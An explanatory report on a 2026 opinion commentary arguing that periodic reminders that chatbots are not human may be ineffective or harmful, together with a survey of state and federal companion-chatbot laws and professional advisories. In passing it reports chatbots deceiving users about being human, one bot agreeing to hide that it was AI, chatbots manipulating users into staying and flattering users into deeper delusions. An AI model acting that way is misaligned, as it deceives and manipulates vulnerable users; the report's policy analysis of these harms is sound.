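# Could reminding people that chatbots are not human harm them?

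## What did the researchers say?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. People use chatbots to write, search and study, and many also use them for company. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for an ongoing, personal, human-like relationship, such as with a friend, a partner or someone to tell about the day. Replika and Character.AI are designed as companion chatbots, while ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that becomes one when somebody treats it that way.

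Most people who seek emotional support from AI use a general-purpose product. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, a commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. It also cites research from Britain's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who sought emotional support from AI used a product sold for companionship. JCOTS reserves the term "companion chatbot" for products that companies design and market as companions, but it concluded that the distinction has little meaning for policy.

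Attachment, in this debate, means a felt emotional bond with a chatbot. In *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, described to the Harvard Gazette users who felt closer to their AI companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member, and who expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other belonging. De Freitas does not regard the bond as a problem in itself. The worry is emotional dependence, which means continuing to rely on a chatbot for emotional support even though doing so harms the user or crowds out other help. De Freitas gives the example of a person who keeps using an app after the chatbot has manipulated them into staying.

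News stories and parents' groups have linked chatbots, including ChatGPT and Character.AI, to suicides among teenagers and young adults, according to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, a Michigan State University interview. Lawmakers have responded in part by requiring operators, the companies that make chatbots available to users, to tell people what they are talking to. A start notice tells users at the beginning of a chat that they are talking to an AI, which some may not yet know. A periodic reminder repeats the message at fixed intervals during the chat. New York requires one at least every three hours, and California has a similar rule centred on minors. Users who see a periodic reminder have therefore been talking for hours and have quite possibly read the start notice already.

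### The commentary and its authors

On February 18, 2026, the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a commentary titled "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". Its first author, Linnea Laestadius, is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Her co-author, Celeste Campos-Castillo, studies media and technology at Michigan State University and draws heavily on sociology.

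The commentary is an opinion paper, and UW-Milwaukee's press release, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, describes it that way near the top. The authors used research that they and others had already published to reason about what reminders might do. They ran no new experiment, so they did not compare users who saw periodic reminders, or any other AI label (a mark telling people that a message or a conversation partner is an AI), with users who did not.

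Their concern for isolated people draws on power-dependence theory, which Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) apply to chatbots in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*. According to this sociological theory, people depend more on a source of support when they have fewer alternatives, so someone whose only confidant is a chatbot depends on it more than someone with five close friends depends on any one of them. Campos-Castillo and her colleagues treat dependency as a continuum that becomes a problem only past a threshold. They suggest that users have crossed it when they find it hard to stop despite being harmed. It follows from the theory that the remedy is to add alternatives. Periodic reminders don't do this, but chatbots could be designed to, for instance by helping people make friends or find local groups.

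### The argument, claim by claim

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that the new rules assume people will depend on a chatbot less if they keep in mind that it is not human. They make six claims in response, and their wording shifts from what studies have found to what might happen.

1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that they are not talking to a human. The authors word this as a finding, and UW-Milwaukee's release refers to "multiple studies".

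2. Knowing this does not stop people from becoming attached. This too they word as a finding. Laestadius's example, in a radio interview with Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, was a study that she and Campos-Castillo had made of people who use Replika. The company openly advertises Replika as an AI, and users still formed long friendships and romances with it.

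3. Reminders may lead people to confide more, and so deepen the attachment. Confiding means telling a person or a chatbot something private; researchers call it self-disclosure. Two parts of this claim appear as findings: people confide in chatbots because they expect no judgment or gossip from a machine, and sharing intimate details strengthens a bond. The authors offer the remaining part, that a reminder sets the process going, only as a possibility. They add a privacy risk, since companion platforms do not have the legal duty of confidentiality that therapists have.

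4. Reminders may sadden or distress people who are isolated. The finding here is what researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox": users draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not human. That a scheduled message would make the sadness worse is a possibility. The authors expect the risk to depend on the conversation, with more harm to someone who came because they were lonely and less during a lighter exchange.

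5. In extreme cases, reminders may feed a wish to "join" the chatbot. Someone who hears that their one companion does not exist in this reality might, the authors fear, think of leaving it. This is the most tentative claim of the six. Campos-Castillo points to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed such a wish, but she does not connect the message with a reminder.

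6. Researchers therefore need to work out the best timing and wording. This is a recommendation. Laestadius wants to know when operators should send reminders and when they should pause them.

The researchers argue that reminders may not work because users already know that chatbots are not human and grow attached anyway. This shows that knowledge and attachment can coexist, but not what happens when a message reminds users mid-conversation, or how much more attached the same people would be if they thought the chatbot was human. A lack of evidence for reminders is also weaker than evidence against them, and the researchers word their claim carefully. In a passage quoted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), they write that there is "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment, and that the evidence suggests reminders "could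 be ineffective".

The same passage describes the lawmakers' aim as preventing "excessive dependency", but goes on to state that no evidence shows that reminders prevent "attachments", which are a different thing. Attachment need not be harmful, as De Freitas holds. Campos-Castillo and her colleagues more or less agree, since they place the harm past a threshold. A reminder could leave people just as fond of a chatbot and still help some of them log off or doubt its advice. Research on attachment alone cannot settle whether reminders do this.

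The claim that reminders are useless is also in tension with the claim that they are dangerous. If a reminder only repeats what users know, it is hard to see why it would help or harm them. Yet the authors' argument requires that reminders be unable to weaken the bond but quite capable of causing confiding or grief. Laestadius gave Kokal a partial answer when she said that people can know a chatbot is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". (Attributing feelings or intentions to something that is not human is known as anthropomorphism.) If so, a reminder might hurt users by disrupting that feeling, even though they learn nothing new from it. But the argument does not rule out that a message strong enough to do this might also loosen the attachment, as lawmakers hope.

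### What the authors do not oppose

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object to one measure, the ongoing reminder. Campos-Castillo told Higley that it was encouraging to see policymakers turn to the direct and immediate risks of AI, but she urged caution about this reminder. She raised no objection to the other proposals she described, including crisis protocols (procedures for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help), limits on persuasive design, and teaching people how AI works.

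Laestadius told Kokal in the interview that she was "fully supportive of guardrails" and that a chatbot should never lie to a user about what it is. She would also prohibit marketing that leaves this ambiguous. She said that both the lying and the ambiguous marketing are happening now. Her position is consistent with a notice at the start of a conversation and with a rule that a chatbot must answer truthfully when a user asks whether it is human. The researchers object to unrequested, timed reminders in the middle of a conversation with someone who knowingly sought out a chatbot.

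The researchers do not call for a ban on reminders. According to UW-Milwaukee's release, reminders may be useful in some contexts if their designers word and time them carefully. In their public statements, neither researcher names anyone harmed by a reminder.

### How the press presented it

The headlines left out much of this. The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* (2026) had "study says" in its headline and "a new study has warned" in its first sentence. A reader would reasonably assume that the researchers had tested reminders and measured the harm, which they had not. Medical Xpress's headline, *Evidence suggests chatbot disclaimers may backfire, strengthening emotional bonds* (2026), made a stronger claim, although the text beneath it correctly referred to an opinion. In the university's release, Campos-Castillo had used the words "evidence suggests"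 about people confiding in chatbots because they know chatbots are not human. The headline applied those words to the effect of disclaimers, but the researchers had written only about what disclaimers could do.

UW-Milwaukee added to this shift in emphasis when it also ran the release under the headline *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, which left out the word "ineffective". The headline gave prominence to the less certain claim, since the warning of harm relies more on inference, while the doubt about whether reminders work relies more on studies of actual users.

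The State News, Michigan State's student newspaper, correctly called the paper an opinion piece in April, though it gave the publication date as March. It also quoted Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student in media and information who studies and uses chatbots, describing the reaction the authors fear. Kim said that being told the conversation was inauthentic would make him feel "miserable" and lonelier than before, because he already knew it. He was imagining a reminder and did not report having received one, and he studies in the same field and at the same university as Campos-Castillo. His comment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

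### What the authors added in interviews

In February, Kokal, who reports for Milwaukee's public radio station, asked Laestadius why she disagreed with the American Psychological Association, which has encouraged developers to build in such notifications. Laestadius replied that most people who open ChatGPT or Replika are well aware that they are talking to an AI. She added that she and Campos-Castillo had found that Replika users were most distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. This is her most concrete evidence that breaking the illusion can hurt, but it is evidence by analogy. Those users were reacting to a companion that had suddenly changed its behaviour towards them, and a standard notice from the operator may feel quite different.

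Laestadius said better evidence is scarce because a proper test would have to follow people in emotional crisis while they used chatbots, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory and hard to get approved by an ethics board. The chatbot companies hold the relevant data, and she would like them to open it to outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

In an April interview with The State News, Campos-Castillo argued that chatbots put some people at more risk than others, and that any risks from reminders would be uneven too, because the people who turn to chatbots often lack social support or medical care. She understood the focus on adolescents but thought it too narrow. Adults also become vulnerable when a life change cuts them off from people they usually see, such as when they retire and leave their work friends. She also reported that the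 young people she talks to overwhelmingly value human support and turn to chatbots because they lack it, or feel that they do. She hopes for chatbots that help people connect with others.

In May she again discussed the causes of demand, telling WXPR in *Wisconsin and Michigan researchers* (2026) that loneliness and poor mental health drive young people to look for other sources of support, and that people like a listener who does not judge and is available at any hour. WXPR, a Wisconsin radio station, called the reminders "warning labels" and ended by reporting that researchers want more study before states adopt broad rules on AI companions. That position is broader than the one the two authors took in February, when they questioned one kind of rule and Laestadius endorsed guardrails in general. None of these outlets quoted a researcher who defended the reminders. By the end of July, JCOTS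 counted 16 states that had already passed laws on chatbots.

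## What must chatbots tell their users, and how often?

When the commentary appeared in February 2026, two states, New York and California, had laws on companion chatbots. By September there were twelve, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). (JCOTS's count of 16 covered laws on chatbots in general.) All twelve states require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. They differ on whether operators must repeat the disclosure, how often and to whom, and some of these differences matter a good deal for Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument. As of December 2026, for instance, New York is still the only state with a rule in force that requires operators to send adults periodic reminders.

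### New York and California

New York's rule is part of the state's General Business Law and has applied since November 2025. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to give users a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the beginning of any interaction with an AI companion, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken or written, and it must state that the user is not communicating with a human. Operators need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The rule applies to adults and children alike, with no exception for users who clearly know they are talking to a chatbot.

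California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026, and sets stricter rules for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell these users that they are interacting with AI. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, it must also remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must notify other users only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and the law sets no schedule for that notice. Replika openly advertises itself as an AI, so its operator could argue that it doesn't have to notify adults in California.

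California's rule for adults is close to what Laestadius has said she would accept, since it applies only where people might not know what they are talking to. The authors' objection can therefore apply only to California's reminders for minors, but it covers New York's reminders for everyone. Campos-Castillo's example of the newly retired adult who has lost touch with friends from work is relevant in New York but not, for now, in California.

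The Californian reminder also combines a statement that the chatbot is not human with a suggestion to take a break. The commentary criticises the statement. A teenager who logs off after reading both may have responded to either, so even good data on what Californian users do next would not show whether the words "not human" had any effect.

### The line about human emotion

According to Michigan State University's account of the commentary, New York's notice must state that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section does not require this harsher wording. It comes from the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), a separate bill (A6767) that Assembly member Vanel introduced in March 2025.

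A6767 is easy to confuse with the law now in force because it too would have added an article 47 to the General Business Law, with a section 1702 headed "Notifications" and a three-hour interval. But A6767 prescribed the notice word for word. Operators would have had to speak it, or print it in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type, and it would have described the companion as a computer program that cannot feel human emotion. The enacted section specifies the fact operators must convey but lets them choose the wording.

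The difference affects both halves of the commentary's argument. Nothing in the enacted notice contradicts a user who finds a chatbot "a bit sentient", in Laestadius's phrase, which helps explain why the notice might do little. The notice in A6767 would have contradicted that belief directly. It might have been better at loosening the attachment, but it might also have hurt more. For someone who has just told a companion about a death in the family, reading that it cannot feel anything is worse news than reading that it is not a person.

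An argument that reminders are harmful therefore overstates the risk from New York's actual law if it relies on the A6767 wording. But some risk remains, because the enacted notice still repeatedly reminds users that the chatbot is not human, which is the fact behind the "bittersweet paradox".

The freedom over wording also matters for the recommended research into better reminders. Operators in New York can already try gentler words, provided that the notice stays clear and states the required fact, but they have much less freedom over timing. Under the "at least every three hours" rule, an operator can send the reminder early, say during a lighter exchange in the third hour. The operator cannot delay it because the user is in distress when it is due, though Laestadius has raised the possibility of pausing reminders. California's rule for minors has the same problem, and a person injured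 by a violation there can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a cautious operator would probably send the reminder anyway.

### The twelve state laws

The table lists the periodic reminders that each law requires. "None" means that the law requires no repeated reminders for adults, though it may still require a single disclosure, as in California. The intervals for Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island come from *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

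| State | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors | Law starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | November 2025 |
| California | None | Every 3 hours, with a prompt to take a break | January 1, 2026 |
| Hawaii | None | Every hour, with a prompt to take a break, or a permanent on-screen disclaimer instead | July 14, 2026 |
| Oregon | None | Every 3 hours, with a prompt to take a break | January 1, 2027 |
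| Washington | Every 3 hours | Every hour | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Every 3 hours | Every hour | 2027 |
| Georgia | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| Idaho | None | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| Iowa | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| Nebraska | None | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | 2027 |

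Seven of the twelve laws cover adults, and six of those seven take effect in 2027. The commentary's concern about isolated adults will therefore apply to many more people then than it does now.

Accounts differ on how often Hawaii requires disclosures because legislators changed the interval late. An earlier version of the bill required disclosures at least every three hours. The conference committee, which settles the differences between the two chambers' versions, changed this to at least once an hour for minors, according to its report to the Hawaii State Legislature. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the hourly requirement. Governor Josh Green signed the act on July 14, and it took effect the same day.

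Hawaii also lets operators meet its rule for minors without sending reminders, by keeping a "persistent visible disclaimer" on the screen throughout the chat. A constant disclaimer cannot interrupt a conversation at a bad moment, but users may stop noticing it.

### Whose age, and which chatbot?

Rules that give minors more reminders than adults depend on identifying who is a minor, and states set different standards for this. California's rule applies only if the operator actually knows a user is a minor, so a 16-year-old who gave a false birth date is treated as an adult. Oregon's covers users whom the operator has "reason to believe" are minors, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients. Hawaii requires actual knowledge or "reasonable certainty". Washington's hourly rule covers known minors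 and any companion chatbot directed at minors, under the Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026). Tobey and colleagues explain that Colorado and Georgia go further by requiring operators to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

An operator could avoid some of this work by giving every user the strictest schedule. *The Rest of the West*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that Washington's hourly rule for minors may push some companies to adopt one-hour notices for all users. Adults would then get reminders three times as often as any state requires for adults. If the commentary is right about isolated adults, Washington's rule for minors could affect them more than the rules for adults do.

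The laws also differ in which products they cover. This matters because, as JCOTS reported, most people who seek emotional support from AI use a general-purpose chatbot. California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do. A chatbot may qualify, whatever its maker intended, if it gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. California also requires that it be capable of meeting a user's social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks these definitions could cover general-purpose chatbots and tutoring systems. Oregon's definition, which the Forum likens to New York's, is based on how the system behaves. The system must remember the user, bring up emotional topics without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Even this definition could cover products that nobody sells as companions.

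The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader still and cover bots that simulate human conversation, according to Tobey and colleagues. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business tools and other narrow uses.

A broad definition reaches people who use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion, but it will probably also reach people who don't. Someone in Washington who spends three hours planning a holiday with a general-purpose chatbot may get the same reminder as someone who spends three hours talking to it about a divorce. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect these two people to react differently, but the timing of reminders depends only on how much time has passed and, in some states, the user's age.

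### Five hours in three states

Suppose that an adult and a 16-year-old each start their first chat of the day with a companion chatbot at 7 p.m. and continue without a pause until midnight. The operator knows their ages and sends only the notices the law requires. Suppose also that Washington's law had already taken effect.

| State | Adult | 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 7 p.m., 10 p.m. | 7 p.m., 10 p.m. |
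| California | None, unless a reasonable person would be misled | 7 p.m., then 10 p.m. with a prompt to take a break |
| Washington | 7 p.m., 10 p.m. | 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 p.m., and midnight if still chatting |

(California's law does not fix a time for the first disclosure to a minor. The table assumes that the operator makes it at the start.)

The adult in New York sees one periodic reminder in five hours, and the next would come at 1 a.m. On a three-hour schedule, a user has to chat for six hours without a break to see a second reminder. This makes harms that would build up with repetition less likely for adults. It doesn't reduce the risk of harm from a single badly timed message, which is the kind that the authors mostly describe.

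After the start notice, the 16-year-old in Washington gets four reminders before midnight. If repeated reminders lead people to confide more, make them sadder or benefit them, the effect should be easiest to find among teenagers who get reminders every hour. Hawaii pairs its hourly reminder with a prompt to take a break and Washington doesn't, so comparing the two states could help separate the effects of the two messages. However, too many operators in Hawaii may choose the permanent disclaimer instead for this comparison to work.

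If the Californian operator did not know the 16-year-old's age, the teenager might see no notices all evening. In Washington, an operator that did not know the teenager's age would show only two notices, unless its chatbot was directed at minors.

### When does a conversation stop "continuing"?

New York's and California's rules apply to "continuing" interactions, and Hawaii's to "continuous" interaction. Washington's refers to "continued" interaction for users in general and "continuous" interaction for minors. Neither New York's section 1702 nor the other three laws define these terms, which matters because few people chat for five hours without getting up.

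*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a chart of the West Coast laws, describes California's text as unclear about how long a pause must be before the three hours start again. The Future of Privacy Forum, where Gluck is a policy analyst, gives the example of a user who steps away for a few minutes to use the bathroom.

A short pause can change the evening's notices. Suppose both users stop at 9:30 p.m. and return at 9:50. If the pause does not end the interaction, the notices in the table stay the same. If it does, the three hours begin again at 9:50, and the next periodic reminder in New York falls at 12:50 a.m., after both have gone to bed. New York doesn't require a second start notice on the same day, so each user there would see only one notice, at 7 p.m., in four hours and forty minutes of chatting. The Californian teenager would also miss the reminder to take a break. In Washington,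 a new interaction would bring a new start notice at 9:50, so the adult would still see two notices, but at different times.

An earlier draft of Washington State's law also required the notice whenever a user began "a new session". The final law dropped that requirement and kept only the notices at the beginning of an interaction and during continued interaction, which leaves operators to decide whether a user who returns after a few hours is beginning a new interaction.

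Oregon's wording may work differently. In Gluck's rendering, the law requires a reminder for minors at least "every three hours of interaction". This could mean total time spent chatting, in which case three one-hour chats would trigger a reminder, and a break would pause the count rather than reset it. The phrase could also mean three hours of continuous chatting.

Operators have some reason to prefer a short reset, since it means fewer interruptions. But Oregon, like California, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives operators a reason to avoid the question by sending more notices than required. Their choice will affect what users see as much as whether notices are due every hour or every three hours.

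### How many people will see a reminder?

The number of reminders people get depends on how long they chat in one sitting rather than how much they use a chatbot in total. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for forty minutes at breakfast, an hour at lunch and two hours at night has used it for more than three and a half hours. If each visit counts as a separate interaction, that person could do this every day for a year and never get a three-hour reminder. Yet turning to a companion chatbot at every free moment is at least as plausible a sign of dependence as one long Saturday session.

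The three-hour rule thus applies to people who have unusually long conversations. These will include some of the isolated users the authors worry about, people absorbed in a role-playing story and, under the broader definitions, people with a lot of work to do. Even if few users reach the third hour, the rule could matter a lot to them, for better or worse. Most users would have seen no periodic reminder, so a study that found no change in the average user's attachment would provide almost no evidence about how the reminder affects those who get it.

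The new laws will not supply the missing figures. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have. The report may include "only the information listed", and the list omits reminders and the length of chats. Hawaii will require a similar report, with the same limit, from 2028. Oregon and Washington require operators to publish their numbers of crisis referrals. None of these reports will show how often a user saw a reminder, or whether the user then logged off, carried on or became upset. Operators could count all of this except perhaps the last. They could fill this gap by opening their data to outside researchers, as Laestadius has requested.

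### What the notice must look like

Washington, like New York, leaves most of the wording to the operator. Its law requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the chatbot is artificial and not human, but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, it does not specify the nature, location or exact content of the notice. A grey banner above the text box might comply, if it is conspicuous enough, and so might a full-screen message that the user has to dismiss. Someone in the middle of describing a panic attack would experience the two very differently, and we might not learn much about one from an experiment on the other.

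Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from generating anything that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. Without such a rule, a chatbot could tell a user, a minute after a reminder, that the reminder was only a legal formality and that the chatbot is a real person who cares. Laestadius would presumably like this part of Washington's law best. But the rule may not stop a chatbot from claiming to feel love, since that is not quite a claim to be human and does not obviously conflict with a notice that doesn't mention feelings.

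### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires these reminders, and the best-known bill has moved away from them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill-summary site PolicyRisk describes a version that would have required every chatbot to tell users it was an AI at the start of a chat and every 30 minutes after that. On that schedule, the two users in the example would have had ten reminders after 7 p.m., the last at midnight.

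Hawley then offered a replacement text in committee, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), which removes the half-hourly reminder. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is not a human being at the start of each conversation, and it could not claim otherwise when a user asked. At "reasonably regular intervals", it would also have to say that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional. This notice might be more useful to a distressed user, since it at least mentions somewhere else to go, but it could also feel like a rebuff. The paper's concern about timing applies to this notice too.

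The replacement would also bar minors from AI companions, so reminders on those products would be irrelevant to them. States could keep their own rules if those rules protected users at least as well as the replacement does, and New York's three-hour reminder would probably survive.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee reported it to the full Senate on May 11, and it does not appear to have advanced since. *GUARD Act*, wtfvote.us' log of the bill's progress, lists it as on the Senate's calendar.

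The House's narrower SAFE BOTs Act would require chatbot providers to tell users under 17 that they are talking to an AI, both at the start and when users ask, according to a summary on the tracking site BillTrack50. After three hours of continuous chat, providers would also have to advise the minor to take a break. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) described the same two duties when a committee advanced the bill in March. In both descriptions, the three-hour message includes California's advice to take a break but not its reminder that the chatbot is not human, so it would avoid most of what the commentary criticises.

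On June 29, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package on children's online safety that includes the SAFE BOTs Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the two chambers were likely to clash, since several senators had already called the House package "toothless".

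## What are the reminders meant to prevent?

Supporters want reminders to prevent deception about what a chatbot is, limit emotional dependence, interrupt very long sessions, and help people with delusions test their beliefs against reality. They often don't distinguish between these aims. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo mainly dispute the idea that reminders limit dependence. Even if they are right, reminders could still be worth sending for one of the other reasons.

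### How a reminder is supposed to help

The simplest thing the reminders are meant to prevent is deception. Someone who thinks a person is typing the replies can learn otherwise from the notice. A notice at the start of the chat prevents most of this deception. Repeating it helps people who missed it, children who did not take it in, and users whose chatbot has since contradicted it. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), gave the example of a chatbot that tells a teenager to come back in half an hour because its parents are calling it to dinner. A notice shown two hours earlier is weak protection against a claim like that. Prinstein complained that most platforms lack the frequent reminders that adolescents need.

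Limiting dependence takes more steps. The reminder has to make the chatbot seem less human, the user has to grow less attached, and the weaker attachment has to lead the user to rely on the chatbot less. The commentary disputes that knowing a chatbot is not human makes users feel less attached to it. Prinstein claimed more modestly that disclosure helps users keep "critical distance", which does not require weaker attachment.

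A reminder can interrupt a long session almost regardless of what it says, because any break gives users a chance to notice how late it is. This can work even on people who know what a chatbot is, so the commentary's point about knowledge does not apply here. But "you have been chatting for three hours" would interrupt just as well, without telling users that their companion is not a person.

Supporters hope reminders can help with delusions because the messages come from the operator rather than the chatbot. The chatbot may have spent hours agreeing with a user's false belief, while the operator's notice is the only thing on the screen that the user's words have not shaped.

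Supporters can also point out that an operator can add a reminder without retraining the model or learning anything about a user's health, and that the user can read it in seconds. A measure this simple would be worth having even if it helped one user in a thousand, provided it did not harm the others. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that the others would be unharmed.

### What California's legislators feared

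Early versions of California's SB 243 had a broader reminder rule than the final law. They would have required operators to remind all users, including adults, every three hours. Staff of two legislative committees wrote analyses of those versions for members to read before they voted.

An April 2025 analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee focuses on addiction and isolation. Staff quoted an essay in MIT Technology Review which warned that people who get used to a flattering companion may lose some of their ability to deal with humans, who have wishes of their own. They also quoted an OpenAI safety report that described early testers who seemed to be forming a bond with GPT-4o. One tester had written to it, "This is our last day together." The rest of the evidence came from news reports and lawsuits about two teenagers, one of whom had died by suicide. Staff justified the reminder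 in half a sentence, as a way to "counteract some of the issues highlighted above".

By July, when the bill reached the Assembly's privacy committee, staff had added deception to the list. Their analysis, also published by the California Legislature, describes a customer-service bot that agreed to hide from a patient that it was an AI. It also describes a Belgian man who came to believe his chatbot was a real person and later died by suicide. He is the clearest example in either document of someone who might have learned something new from a reminder.

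The July analysis nevertheless ranks deception below dependence. Trade groups had objected that California already had a law against deceptive bots, and staff replied that the bill's focus "is not just deception; it's the emotional entanglement". This is an awkward defence of the reminder, because telling people that a chatbot is not human is an obvious remedy for deception, but staff did not explain why it would also remedy entanglement. Neither analysis cites a study of whether reminders work.

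Staff did cite figures on how people use companion chatbots. In MIT Media Lab research, about 12% of users had turned to them because they were lonely, and 14% wanted to discuss mental health or personal problems. Character.AI's users averaged around two hours a day. Even if the average user spent that time in one sitting, they would log off about an hour before the first periodic reminder.

Paediatricians, psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported the bill, but the letters that staff quoted mostly concern parts of it other than the reminders. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch welcomed the limits on unpredictable rewards, which encourage compulsive use. Common Sense Media argued that companion chatbots spare young people the conflict and emotional effort of real relationships. Of the supporters quoted, only the Transparency Coalition,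 which campaigns for AI regulation, specifically praised the reminders.

The bill's opponents said more about the reminders. TechNet and other business groups called periodic reminders unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots, which they thought were much less likely to deceive anyone than a realistic character. They also worried about lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that stopped a notice from appearing at the three-hour mark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that several parts of the bill violated free speech, including its crisis protocol, but the passages that staff quoted do not criticize the reminder. None of the quoted opponents suggested that a reminder might upset the person who read it. Legislators therefore weighed the reminder's burden on companies but, at least in these two documents, not any risk to users.

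### What psychologists and doctors recommend

The most prominent professional support for reminders comes from the *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, which the American Psychological Association published in November 2025 with a panel of fifteen outside experts. It covers both general-purpose chatbots and wellbeing apps, and states that developers must "clearly and persistently disclose that the user is interacting with an AI".

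"Persistently" is looser than the state laws because the advisory gives no interval. A permanent label at the top of the screen would arguably satisfy it as well as a message every three hours. The disclosure is also only one part of the recommendation, which calls for developers to encourage breaks, limit what a chatbot remembers so that it does not seem to be in a continuous relationship, and remove features that make it seem human.

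The panel's reasoning begins with people's tendency to see chatbots as human, which developers strengthen with avatars, warm replies and flattery. According to the American Psychological Association, users often do not understand the nature of the relationship, which leaves them open to exploitation. Many chatbots also tend to agree with users and validate their beliefs, and a person can get stuck in a cycle in which the chatbot amplifies unhealthy thoughts. The panel adds that the illusion of human connection makes people more willing to reveal sensitive information. If so, reminding people that a chatbot is not human should lead them to confide in it less, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect that it could lead them to confide more.

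The advisory addresses consumers of all ages but lists groups at higher risk: adolescents, people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, people prone to disordered thinking, socially isolated people, and people in poor or rural areas with little access to mental health care. Isolated people are also the commentary's main concern. Both sides think a chatbot can become a substitute for human company, but they disagree about how a reminder affects someone who already uses one that way. The panel acknowledges that for some young and vulnerable people a chatbot may be "their only private or psychologically safe outlet", but it does not discuss how a persistent notice would affect them.

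The association had asked for repeated reminders more explicitly in June 2025, in a separate advisory on adolescents. According to WRVO (2025), a public radio station, it suggested that AI tools periodically remind young people that they are interacting with a bot, or encourage them to seek out other people. The Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* summarises the reasons: adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy and purpose, and time with a chatbot may displace relationships they need for their development. Prinstein also testified that toddlers with talking toys are unlikely to understand that the voice is not a real person. A written notice would be useless to a toddler, so Prinstein's summary of recommendations presents disclosure as a help to caregivers.

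Other recommendations differ on how often to repeat the reminder. The American Medical Association wants disclosure to be a meaningful part of the conversation, not buried in the fine print, which a single good notice at the start could satisfy. A commentary in Tech Policy Press proposes regular reminders that a chatbot is not a person, a therapist or a friend, and that it makes errors. It also proposes ending conversations after a set period and erasing past chats. The reminder about errors may be the most useful, because a user can accept that a chatbot is a machine and still trust it too much.

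The neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion wrote the *Nature* comment *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (2025) after seeing people react to the slightest emotional cue even when they knew it was artificial. Study participants show measurable bodily responses to videos of computer-generated avatars that look sad or afraid. This helps explain why supporters of reminders think one notice at the start is too little, since hours of warm replies still affect the user after the notice has scrolled away. But if people respond to cues they know are artificial, telling them again may not stop the response. Changing the cues, as the APA also recommends, looks like a more direct solution.

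### Does heavy use do harm?

The case for limiting dependence or interrupting long sessions rests on the assumption that heavy chatbot use is bad for people. Two large trials provide evidence on this, though neither tested reminders.

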